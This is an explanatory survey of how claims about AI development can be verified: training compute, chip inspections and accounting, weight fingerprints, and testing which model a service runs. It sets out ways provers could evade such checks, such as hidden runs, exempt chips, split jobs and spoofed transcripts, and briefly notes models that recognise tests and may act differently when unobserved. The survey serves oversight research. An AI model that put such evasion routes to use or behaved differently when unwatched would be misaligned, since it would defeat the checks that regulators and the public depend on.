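# Process, artifact and property claims about AI development: what can be verified and what follows from it

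## What a verifiable claim about AI development is

AI verification is the practice of checking what companies and governments claim about the AI systems they build and run. A company may state how much computing power it used to develop a model, that its chatbot runs the same model that outside testers examined, or that the model will not help anyone make a weapon. Customers, regulators and rival states have reasons to doubt such claims, and most of the evidence is in data centers and internal records that outsiders never see. Research on how to check these claims has developed since about 2020, drawing on financial auditing, computer security and nuclear arms control.

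### From data to a deployed model

A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed layout of arithmetic steps, and weights, or parameters, which are the numbers used in those steps. The weights start out random. In training, a program runs the model on text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or part of one) with the actual next token, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and skill that no engineer programmed. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

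The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey that governments initiated at the AI Safety Summit, describes how developers usually build a model. They gather and clean data, then pre-train on it to produce a "base model" with general knowledge, which often takes more computing than any other stage. They fine-tune the base model on curated feedback and specialized data, sometimes in several rounds, then deploy it to users and monitor what happens. According to the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training (everything after pre-training) and from extra computing at the time of use, rather than from size alone. A statement about how a company pre-trained a model may therefore leave out much of what made it capable.

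"The model" is also ambiguous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a leading developer has many checkpoints, variants with different post-training, internal research models and versions for particular customers. The developer also wraps each of them in software, such as standing instructions, filters and search tools, that changes what users can get out of it. Anyone who checks a claim has to ask which of these versions it concerns.

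Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, use two terms from computer security: the prover is the party that tries to show its compliance, and the verifier is the party that checks it. The prover can be a company or, where states have an agreement, a government, and the verifier can be a public body or a third party. Checking starts from a declaration, the prover's own report of its chips, training runs, data or models. A prover may lie in its declaration, or report a breach truthfully and hope that nobody notices. Since weights and code are among a developer's most valuable secrets, Baker and colleagues want declarations to pass through technology that lets the verifier run agreed tests without extracting the contents.

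### Evidence short of proof

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) responded to the complaint that outsiders could not tell whether AI companies followed the ethical principles they had adopted. It proposed that developers make verifiable claims, which it defined as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely the statements are to be true.

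A falsifiable claim cannot be vague. One of the report's sample claims is a developer's promise to follow data usage protocols it has already specified, and an access log could show that the developer broke that promise. Another is a promise to act broadly in line with society's interests, which would be hard to refute with any record.

The word "likely" distinguishes this kind of verification from formal verification, the branch of computer science that seeks a mathematical proof that a technical claim is certainly true, given a set of assumptions. A programmer can sometimes prove that a piece of software never divides by zero, but a verifier can't prove from a data center's electricity bill what the engineers inside were training. The verifier collects records, measurements, test results and testimony, and reaches a degree of confidence. Baker and colleagues mention 90% as a level that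 a verifier might accept.

Verification in this sense also differs from evaluation. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim about training compute, and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterizes a system or the organization behind it. Verification often follows evaluation. After one party evaluates a model and reports a score, another has to verify that the test took place as described and on that model.

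The 2020 report closes with a warning about its own proposal. Narrow properties of a system are easier to verify than general ones, and the general ones tend to be what society cares about. Safety as a whole is harder to establish than a score on one safety metric. (The report adds that people may never bother to check a checkable claim, and that those whom a false claim harms may lack the power to do anything about it.)

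The four levels of assurance in the 2026 audit proposal illustrate this tension, though the proposal does not present them that way. They range from an engagement of a few weeks to continuous inspection designed to catch deliberate deception, and each comes with a sample conclusion. At the lowest level, the auditors report that in three weeks they found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At the second, they report that they reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. At the third, they confirm that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size, and at the fourth, that the company kept to restrictions on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities. The more demanding audits would examine capabilities too, but as the level of assurance rises, the sample conclusions shift from what the system can do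 toward what the company did.

### Three kinds of claim about one model

Suppose a developer makes process, artifact and property claims about a hypothetical model M, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. This three-way division is a tool for analysis, and the published proposals divide claims in their own ways.

A **process claim** is about what somebody did, including the computing power, data and code they used and the runs they did or did not carry out. M's developer claims to have trained it on filtered data with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly six operations per parameter per token. Because these events are over by the time anyone checks, the verifier works from traces such as logs, power readings, surviving checkpoints and the memories of staff. Process claims can also be negative, such as "We carried out no other large run." This claim covers every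 chip the developer could have used, and a single hidden run would make it false.

An **artifact claim** is about particular weights, including which they are, what they contain and where they run. The developer puts M's weight file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string and gives a different string if even one number in the file changes. This string is the file's fingerprint, *h*. The developer claims that the weights with fingerprint *h* came from the declared run and are the ones it serves to customers. If it published *h* early, it made a cryptographic commitment, which means it can no longer swap the file unnoticed. Anyone who holds the file can easily check it against *h*, but it is much harder to find out where the file came from or whether a distant server runs it.

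A **property claim** is about what a model can do (its capabilities) or tends to do (its dispositions). The developer of M claims that M cannot materially help a novice make a biological weapon, and that M behaves the same when unobserved. Both claims address realistic concerns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, and that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

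Both halves of M's property claim fit the 2020 definition poorly. The first half is not falsifiable until "materially" and "novice" have thresholds. Even then, one novice who succeeds with M's help refutes it, but no number of failed attempts proves it, because a better effort might have worked. The second half, about unobserved behavior, is hard to test because an open test is itself an observation. Evidence has to come from tests that M does not distinguish from ordinary use, records of real deployment, or analysis of how M's weights work.

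The three kinds of claim can be true or false independently of one another. The developer may report its compute honestly and serve exactly the weights it says it serves, but still be wrong about what M can do. Or M may be harmless even though the developer lied about its compute. Watching M's behavior also doesn't reveal its history. Baker and colleagues give the example of a model that is open to malicious use, either because someone fine-tuned its safeguards away or because the safeguards were never good enough. The two cases look the same from outside, but a regulator would want to respond to them differently.

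### Bridging assumptions

Much of the debate over AI verification concerns whether evidence for one kind of claim can serve as evidence for another. A scheme from the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin helps show what that inference requires. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on his work, describe it as an exchange between a speaker and a challenger. The speaker asserts a claim, the challenger asks what it is based on, and the speaker gives facts, which Toulmin calls data. The challenger may accept all of them and still ask, "How do you get there?" The speaker answers with a warrant, a general statement that facts of this sort entitle a person to conclusions of that sort. A challenger who doubts the warrant can ask for backing, such as a statute, a set of statistics or a series of experiments. Warrants differ in strength, which is why arguments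 include qualifiers like "probably". Warrants also have exceptions, which Toulmin calls conditions of rebuttal.

Suppose that M's developer shows that its filter removed all papers on dangerous pathogens from the training data, and concludes that M cannot help a novice make a weapon. The developer is inferring a property of M from facts about the process. The warrant for this inference is that a model which never trained on such papers lacks the abilities they would have given it. Confirming that the filter removed every paper does not test this warrant. Its backing would have to come from other evidence, such as experiments that compare models trained with and without the filter. The warrant also has exceptions, since M might retrieve the papers with a search tool, or a user might fine-tune M on them.

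A **bridging assumption** is a warrant of this sort, a premise that must hold before evidence for one kind of claim supports a claim of another kind. Toulmin thought of warrants as licenses to infer and resisted treating them as hidden premises, but the word "assumption" is more useful to a verifier because it prompts them to ask whether the premise is true. Like Toulmin's warrants, a bridging assumption is general, has exceptions and needs evidence of its own.

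Safety engineers already write arguments in this form. The Claims, Arguments and Evidence framework, common in the nuclear, aviation and defense industries, draws on a later textbook that Toulmin wrote with Richard Rieke and Allan Janik. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* uses the framework as a model for claims about AI. In the framework, an "assumption" is a claim that someone asserts without justification.

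Some proposals openly rely on such an assumption. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) grants that an ideal agreement might permit dangerous development only after international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The paper says AI safety is currently too poorly understood for that, so it uses limits on pre-training compute as a proxy. An inspector who finds that a run stayed under the limit has confirmed a process claim. To conclude anything about danger, the inspector must also assume that runs below the limit do not produce the dangerous models. Baker and colleagues make the same point about technical rules in general, cautioning that even solid proof that a model took fewer than X operations, or scored below Y on a risk test, does not settle whether the rule addresses the concern that prompted it.

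Inferring a model's behavior in use from tests of its weights also requires assuming that the model is deployed in the configuration the testers saw. Brundage and colleagues' 2026 proposal describes "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the component examined but wrong about the whole system. For example, the company might keep the same checkpoint but enable a new tool or loosen a filter. The test results for M could then mislead even if the company served exactly the weights, with fingerprint *h*, that the testers examined.

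### How other authors divide the field

Existing surveys organize the subject differently. The 2020 report groups its mechanisms under institutions (outside audits, rewards for finding flaws), software (audit trails, tools for interpreting a model's inner workings) and hardware (secure chips, precise measurement of compute). These groups classify the means of checking rather than the content of claims, so software includes both audit trails, which record a process, and interpretability tools, which probe a property. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) sorts verification problems under data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. Its column for models includes both verifying model properties and "proof of learning", which aims to show that a particular training run produced particular weights.

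The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short 2025 brief, mixes process, artifact and property claims. Its definition of AI verification includes a list of things a party might attest to, and a later box adds five more. Sorting them by kind shows where the boundaries are clear and where the wording allows more than one classification.

| Item in the brief | Kind of claim | Reason |
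|---|---|---|
| Properties of a training run | Process | They describe what the developer did |
| Application of safety tests and mitigations | Process | That the mitigations work would be a property claim |
| Evaluation results on capabilities and propensities | Property | The score also depends on which weights the testers had |
| Uses at inference time; use in a particular industry | Process, with an artifact claim inside | Someone used the system for a purpose, and particular weights did the work |
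| Size and speed of compute; number of chips and their energy use | None directly | An inventory of equipment limits which process claims can be true |
| Adherence to declared protocols | Process or property | It depends on whether the developer or the AI system has to adhere |
| Data and training practices | Process | They describe what went into the run |
| Location of deployment | Artifact | It concerns where the weights run |

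The protocols entry matters most in practice. Read literally, the brief's phrase "AI systems follow declared protocols" is a claim about a disposition. If the protocol is a testing schedule for the developer's staff, the same phrase is a process claim, which an auditor could settle from records.

The Board acknowledges that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify directly, even for the people who built them. It lists what parties could verify now or soon: the amount, allocation and location of compute, the provenance of training data, and compliance with protocols for safety evaluation and mitigation. The list omits capabilities and propensities, which are part of the Board's definition of verification. Compliance with evaluation protocols comes closest to covering them, but a developer can comply fully with a protocol whose tests are weak.

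## Process claims: computing power, data and training runs

Most process claims concern the amount of compute, the content of the training data, the training method and settings, or the absence of other large runs. For example, M's developer could claim that it used 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, filtered papers on dangerous pathogens out of the text, used no reinforcement learning (training in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes), and did no other run of similar size.

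*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists compute, data and settings among the facts a verifier could establish by monitoring training. Examples include whether a language model's training text contains code for exploiting security flaws, and what fraction of the training steps used reinforcement learning. A rule can also tie such facts to a property claim. One of Shavit's sample rules would cap a model's benchmark scores only if the developer had used more than X FLOP of reinforcement learning to teach it to write code.

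### Positive and negative claims

A positive claim is a claim that something happened, such as that M's run used a given amount of compute. The developer can support it with records of that run. "No other large run took place" is a negative claim. Records of M's run can't establish it, however detailed they are, because evidence against it might be in another building or country.

The developer's claim that its data filter let no pathogen papers through is a negative claim, but it covers only M's dataset, which a verifier with access can search in full. To rule out a hidden training run, someone would first have to list every chip on which it could have taken place.

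Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work by whether the use of chips was declared. For declared uses, the verifier checks that the declarations are accurate and that the declared work follows the rules. For undeclared uses, it checks that the known data centers ran no large undeclared jobs and that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips. A verifier that only wants to confirm a positive claim can skip or simplify some of these checks, but confirming a negative claim requires the checks on undeclared use.

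A claim that no large training run took place can be checked because a chip can do only a limited amount of computation in an hour. If verified work fills nearly all the hours of nearly all the chips, too little computing power remains for a large hidden run. Baker and colleagues prefer to count chips rather than other inputs because high-end AI chips are specialized and physically conspicuous. Electricity has many other uses, and a stolen algorithm or a dataset can be carried on a small drive.

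Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that the same gap undermines rules that never mention compute. A company that has promised to delay internal use of a new model can break the promise on chips that nobody effectively monitors. This seems right for any rule about activities that need many chips, though it matters less for those that need only a few.

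### The arithmetic for M

The estimate for M's training compute comes from a rule of thumb. When a model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. The total is therefore

6 × (70 × 10⁹ parameters) × (15 × 10¹² tokens) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The rule works well on Chinchilla, the 2022 DeepMind model named in Shavit's title, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with the 5.76 × 10²³ that Shavit lists.

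We can convert operations into time using the speed of the H100, an Nvidia data-center chip with a peak rate of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory or other chips, so we assume 40% utilization, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A cluster of 4,096 H100s does about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and finishes the run in 3.8 million seconds, or about 45 days, using 4.4 million chip-hours.

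Several assumptions went into this:

- **M is a dense model**, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. If M used 10 billion of its 70 billion at a time, the run would take 9 × 10²³ FLOP, a seventh as much.
- **The peak rate is for 16-bit numbers.** With 8-bit numbers, an H100's peak roughly doubles, and the run could finish in about half the time without a change in the number of operations.
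- **The developer discarded no runs.** Failed attempts, restarts and the small experiments that determined M's settings all used chips too.
- **There was no reinforcement learning.** In reinforcement learning the model first generates a large number of attempts, which costs compute even when the developer never trains on most of them.

So "M took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP" could be true of the final run but far too low for the whole project. A verifier therefore needs to know which activities count before measuring the compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) addresses this problem with seven principles for standards that are practical, hard to game and don't discourage responsible risk management. The last aim can conflict with the others. If safety testing counts toward a threshold, a developer just below it has a reason to test less, but if it doesn't count, the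 developer has a reason to label other work as safety testing.

### Shavit's monitoring scheme

Shavit's proposal addresses positive and negative claims together. He assumes a "covert adversary", a prover that wants to break the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. The scheme has three parts.

The first is on the chip. A large model's weights don't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a training cluster holds part of them. Firmware, the low-level software built into the chip, would occasionally freeze the chip, copy its part of the weights to the prover's storage and compute a hash of the copy. It would keep the hash where the prover cannot alter it, or send it to a server that the verifier trusts. These snapshots have to come at random times, since a prover who knew the schedule could swap in compliant weights just beforehand. Shavit's calculations use an average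 of one snapshot per chip every ten days.

The second part takes place at the data center. A snapshot alone is a meaningless list of numbers, so the prover also keeps a training transcript, the record of data, code, settings and checkpoints said to have produced the weights. The prover gives the verifier hashes of the transcript, which commit the prover to one version of it. Later, the two parties open the transcript inside a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both trust, with no outside connection. They check that the transcript could have produced the snapshot, usually by repeating short stretches of the training, and that the data and settings follow the rules. This works only if the verifier can recognize a spoof, a false transcript built to pass the first check. Shavit left that as an open problem in 2023.

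The third part is the supply chain. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make the relevant chips, which makes it feasible to track each chip from the factory to its owner and record it in a directory. Inspectors then pick chips at random from the directory and treat any missing chip as a warning sign. For each chip they find, they check the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

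Random sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. Suppose the rules set a threshold at M's compute, and a developer with 100,000 H100s secretly continues a run for another 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, spreading the work over a year to use as few chips as possible. At full speed, that takes about 200 chips, or 0.2% of the stock. Each of those chips has a 95% chance of having logged a snapshot within the past 30 days. One random inspection therefore catches the run with probability *q* ≈ 0.0019, and *n* inspections catch it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. By Shavit's formula, a 90% chance of catching the run takes about 1,200 inspections a year.

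The example uses a run of twice the threshold because Shavit only guarantees detection of runs that go well past it. A snapshot from below the threshold doesn't show a violation, since the developer might have stopped there. A verifier who wanted to detect runs of M's size would set the threshold at half of M's compute and inspect about twice as many chips.

Shavit also estimates the worldwide effort. If the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

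These numbers apply only to chips that run the logging firmware. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Other chips are used for climate modeling or similar work, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to confirm from the chip that such a job is not AI training. He would therefore exempt some chips, which weakens the negative claim to "no prohibited run took place on the chips we let you monitor". If the exempt chips include 200 fast ones in the same network, the developer in the example could carry out the prohibited run on them.

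### Compute accounting

Baker and colleagues describe another way to check for undeclared work, called compute accounting, which doesn't require trusting the prover's own chips. The verifier uses sensors outside the chips, such as electricity meters, to estimate how much work a data center did in total, then subtracts the work that the declared jobs explain. But neither a busy chip nor a high power reading directly shows how many operations took place. Utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the programmers' skill.

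The simplest of their three options is to count the hours in which chips were active and assume that the declared jobs ran efficiently. Suppose the meters show 4.4 million active chip-hours for M. Baker and colleagues note that training runs commonly reach about 50% utilization. At that rate, M's declared 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would account for only 3.5 million chip-hours, leaving 900,000, a fifth of the total, unaccounted for. An honest developer that reached only 40% utilization would therefore appear to be hiding computation. If the verifier accepts 40% instead, a dishonest developer that reached 50% can use the spare hours for a hidden run of about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice Chinchilla's compute.

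The choice of utilization thus trades false alarms against missed violations. Baker and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap by modeling the best achievable utilization for each job and giving honest developers technical help to reach it. This help would transfer technology to a rival, but they think the gains are small enough to make that tolerable.

The verifier can also estimate operations from power, by multiplying the chips' power draw by their energy efficiency at each moment and summing over the period. Efficiency depends on the type of operation, the clock speed and the weather. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, its engineers saw throughput vary by 1–2% with the time of day. Training programs also often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later. The chip does those operations twice, but a formula like the one for M counts them once. The verifier therefore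 has to limit how much recomputation it will accept as an explanation for the difference between the two counts.

The last option is to check whether the pattern of power use over time fits the declared job. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies this approach to the current that a chip draws. The check can catch a change of method that the utilization estimate misses, but a prover might manage to run the declared job in fewer hours and keep its pattern.

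All three options assume that the declared jobs are genuine. A prover could pad a program with useless instructions and declare them as work, so the verifier also has to inspect the code. A prover could also split a violation between categories, taking some unaccounted hours from known data centers and the rest from a small hidden one, with neither part large enough to raise an alarm. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues would add a buffer, for example by setting the threshold for each check at half of the overall threshold.

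Other designs rely on the data that passes between machines. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that records this traffic with network taps and reruns the declared work, so that the two sides don't have to trust any of the same digital components. A companion piece, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, gives a reasonable standard for any such system, which is that evasion should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. What counts as too small depends on the rule, since an error that is harmless under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP could hide a hundred violations of a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

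### Finding chips that nobody declared

Compute accounting covers only the data centers the verifier knows about. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Wasil, Reed and colleagues, examines ten ways to detect unauthorized training or unauthorized data centers and groups them by how much cooperation they need.

The first group, called "national technical means" after the arms control term, needs little or no access to the suspected country. It consists of remote sensing (such as satellite images), whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The second group consists of inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, which the suspected country must allow. The third depends on rules about hardware, so that chips can be used to prove their location or report their activity.

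For a negative claim, satellite images and customs records help to complete the list of chips. A satellite can reveal a building with the cooling equipment of a data center, and customs records can reveal chips that never reached their stated buyer. Finding out what a known data center is computing instead requires access, special hardware or an informant. Shavit's scheme combines access with hardware rules, while Baker and colleagues' sensors need access but can work with existing chips.

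The less intrusive methods are also the ones ready to use now. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. On this view, states that agreed to pause training now would probably have to close their data centers and check on each other with inspectors and satellites. Better technical tools would later allow the data centers to reopen.

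A negative claim can be easier to check if it is broader. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between checking that chips only run permitted models (inference) and checking that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui considers limits on training arguably harder to verify, but they would let some training continue. If the claim is "no training at all on these chips", the verifier doesn't have to measure each run but still has to prevent evasion. For example, reinforcement learning needs huge numbers of model outputs, which a prover could produce under cover of ordinary use and smuggle to a training site elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes recomputing outputs closely enough to block this smuggling.

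### Logging a company's own workloads

Process claims are hardest to verify in treaties between rivals. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, start with a single company that wants to show how it divides its compute. They aim to slow AI development by moving chips away from research that makes models more capable, and the company must be able to prove that it has done so.

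Under this design, the company logs every job in a database. Each entry records the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and the user. Entries for research jobs also include the code, the datasets and pointers to any other jobs or AI agents they started. Entries for inference record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output goes into training. The company converts the hours on different chips to a common unit, then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. Chips that are switched off or unused go into a separate category. In an invented example, 64% of the compute goes to capabilities research, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% is idle.

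The company would publish the totals perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research. A third-party auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements are punished, such as financial filings, partly because executives who face liability will check their own staff.

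The weak point of the log is how jobs are classified. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they admit they have no crisp definition. Two of the loopholes that worry them most are compute outside the company and the misclassification of capabilities work, and they note that both can arise without anyone intending to deceive. A researcher who sincerely regards a project as safety work may be wrong about its effects, and an auditor would need to understand the research to notice the mistake. Because the label describes how a job will affect future models, it is more than a pure process claim.

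Dean and Larsen say that their baseline method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. On the blog of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest capping the share of capabilities research at 15%. They also say there that they released the plan quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail. No company has yet built the system they describe, so the 6% is best read as a target.

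If the 6% error is a share of a company's total compute, a company that reports 15% could be at 21%. That would still be a large cut from 64%, so the error is tolerable for Dean and Larsen's purpose. It is much less tolerable for a claim that no other large run took place. A company with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization performs about 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, and 6% of that is about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for twelve runs the size of M's.

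Whether the error could hide a run depends on its cause. Honest mistakes are scattered over thousands of log entries and may partly cancel out, but a dishonest company would put the whole margin in one place, where it amounts to 6,000 chips working all year. To rule out even one hidden run of M's size by accounting alone, the error would have to be below 0.5%, or below 0.05% for a company with a million chips, because the same percentage can hide a larger run as the company buys more chips. Shavit's inspections don't have this problem in the same form, because one incriminating snapshot exposes a run however small its share of the total. But they depend on the firmware and the transcripts being genuine, which is a good reason to combine them with accounting.

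### Hard cases

**Synthetic data.** Suppose a third of M's training text, 5 trillion tokens, came from another model with 400 billion parameters. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this text took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate, nearly two thirds as much as M's own run. A claim about "training compute" may or may not include this computation. Data claims also become harder to interpret, because M's developer can truthfully report that its filter removed every pathogen paper even if the model that generated the synthetic text was trained on all of them. Baker and colleagues suggest that provers trace a sample of their data to its origin and, for synthetic data, hand over the program that produced it. They concede that the verifier may need another round of auditing, since someone could also design that program to mislead. A useful data claim for M would therefore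 either cover the generating model's training data or explicitly exclude it.

**Distillation.** In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). A student with 7 billion parameters that trains on a trillion tokens of M's output needs 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, 150 times less than M's training took. Generating that output takes another 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, over three times the student's own training. A declaration that lists only the student's run would be accurate but would omit most of the computation behind the student. If the student's developer bought the output from M's developer, the omitted computation happened on somebody else's chips and would not appear even in a perfect log of the student's developer's chips. The declaration therefore needs an entry for the teacher, even when another developer owns it.

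**A run split over several sites.** Training should count as one run if the work ends up in one set of weights, regardless of how many buildings or owners are involved. Four data centers that each do a quarter of the training and merge their updates into the same weights are therefore carrying out one run. Shavit worries that several firms could each lend a few chips to a joint run, perhaps on a government's orders, so that an audit of any one firm would find little. He proposes sampling chips from all owners as though they were a single owner, which takes more inspections.

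A prover can also report one long run as a series of short ones, each starting from the previous one's final weights. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce from a short seed, so that a continuation cannot pass as a new run. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call splitting or altering jobs to avoid regulation "compute structuring" and derive a way for cloud providers to detect it. However, a cloud provider sees only its own customers' jobs, so detecting a run spread over several providers would require them to share some records.

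Fine-tuning M on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 29 chip-hours at 40% utilization. Sixteen H100s could do it in under two hours. The job uses one part in 150,000 of M's original compute, far below the error of any accounting method described here, yet it might be enough to remove M's safeguards. Shavit's scheme and that of Baker and colleagues both exclude such small jobs, partly because checking them would mean monitoring ordinary computers. For a rule about training data, for example, Baker and colleagues would aim to verify that 90% of a frontier model's data complies, but not necessarily all of it. M's developer can therefore support "we carried out no other run above 10²⁴ FLOP" much better than "we never trained M again". To find out whether someone has altered M, a verifier does better to compare the weights with the fingerprint *h*.

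## Artifact claims: the identity, contents and origin of model weights

Developers make four kinds of artifact claim. For M, they might read as follows:

- Identity: "These are the weights that the outside testers examined."
- Contents: "The file holds a dense model with 70 billion parameters."
- Deployment: "Customers who pay for M get answers computed with these weights."
- Exclusivity: "No other copy or variant of M is in use."

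A verifier needs only the weights file to check identity and contents. Checking a claim about deployment requires evidence about a remote server, and checking a claim of exclusivity requires evidence about every computer that could hold a copy. The origin of the weights is a separate question that links artifact claims to process claims.

### Exact identity

At 16 bits per number, M's weights take up 140 gigabytes. If the developer's and verifier's copies have the same hash, they are the same for all practical purposes.

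But two files can differ while the models behave almost identically. Providers often round weights to save memory (quantization). Rounding M's weights to 8 bits halves the file and changes its hash, but may hardly affect the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues compared five open models with their 8-bit versions in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. The loss can be larger, as when Llama-3-8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a set of math problems.

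A programmer can change most of a model's weight file without changing what the model computes, apart from tiny rounding errors. The hidden units in a layer of a neural network have no natural order, so the programmer can shuffle them and rearrange the connecting weights to match.

The opposite problem, a change in behavior that leaves the base file's hash the same, is more serious for safety. One cause is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a provider trains separately and adds to the model's calculations. An adapter is often less than 1% of the model's size but can change its behavior a great deal. A system prompt, the standing instruction that a provider puts before each conversation, can do the same. When Cai and colleagues used one to tell Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models usually answered as if they were.

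An identity claim about a deployed system should cover the adapters, system prompt, filters and sampling settings as well as the base weights. The developer can list these in one file and publish the file's hash. Quantized versions can have their own entries. If the developer discloses how it rounded the weights, a verifier can repeat the rounding on the original weights and check that the result has the declared hash.

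A verifier can check a contents claim by opening the file, counting the numbers in it and running the model. A verifier without the file can still learn a little from a service that returns the probability of every possible next token. The last layer of a language model might turn a list of 8,192 internal values into scores for more than 100,000 tokens. The lists of scores would then vary in at most 8,192 independent directions, however many prompts the verifier sends. By counting these directions, the verifier can recover the model's width, which is the number of internal values in the list. Cai and colleagues note that several large providers removed or restricted the feature that allowed this after researchers showed how to exploit it.

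### Templates and attributes

Nuclear inspectors face a similar choice between matching an object to a reference and measuring its characteristics. They may need to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead without learning how the warhead works. In the template method, they record the radiation from an item that both sides accept as genuine and compare later items with it. In the attribute method, their equipment checks agreed characteristics, such as whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium exceeds a set mass, and whether it is weapons-grade. The equipment displays only a pass or a fail. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on attribute measurements from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative.

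Template matching works only if the reference item is genuine. If the first "warhead" was a fake, any later item that matches it will be a fake too. An attribute check needs no reference item, but a lump of plutonium that is not a warhead could pass it.

For M, the fingerprint *h* works as a template and the parameter count is an attribute. Two warheads of the same design never give exactly the same radiation reading, so inspectors have to allow some tolerance, which a cheater might exploit. A hash allows no tolerance, so it rejects even harmless changes. Like other templates, though, it is useful only if it was taken from the right item. If the testers examined a different checkpoint from the one with fingerprint *h*, a perfect match doesn't show that their results apply to the matched weights.

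In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That version ranked second, but Meta had tuned it for conversation and did not release it. LMArena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer. When they added the released version, it ranked around 32nd.

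Meta's announcement had mentioned the experimental version, so the identity claim was not plainly false. Readers mistakenly took a score for one set of weights as evidence about another set with the same name. Publishing a hash of the weights beside each score would help, since anyone could compare it with the hash of the download. But if a leaderboard reaches the model through the developer's own servers, the hash is only the developer's claim about which model is answering, and the leaderboard would still have to check it.

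### Checking which model a service runs

Asking a model to identify itself doesn't work well. Cai and colleagues found that models often gave the correct family and developer, but gave the correct size or precision less than 5% of the time.

An auditor with a copy of the weights could instead turn off random sampling, so that the model always picks the most probable token, and check whether the service and the local copy produce identical text. When Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts on several services, the outputs never matched exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result, and that order depends on the chip, the software and how many other users the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model gave 80 different outputs to the same prompt over 1,000 runs with random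 sampling off.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared distributions of answers. They took 25 prompts and collected an average of 10 continuations per prompt from a trusted copy of the model and from the model under test, each up to 50 tokens long. They defined the similarity *k* of two continuations as the number of positions at which both have the same token. If *a* and *a′* are continuations from the trusted copy and *b* and *b′* are from the other model, the distance between the two sources is

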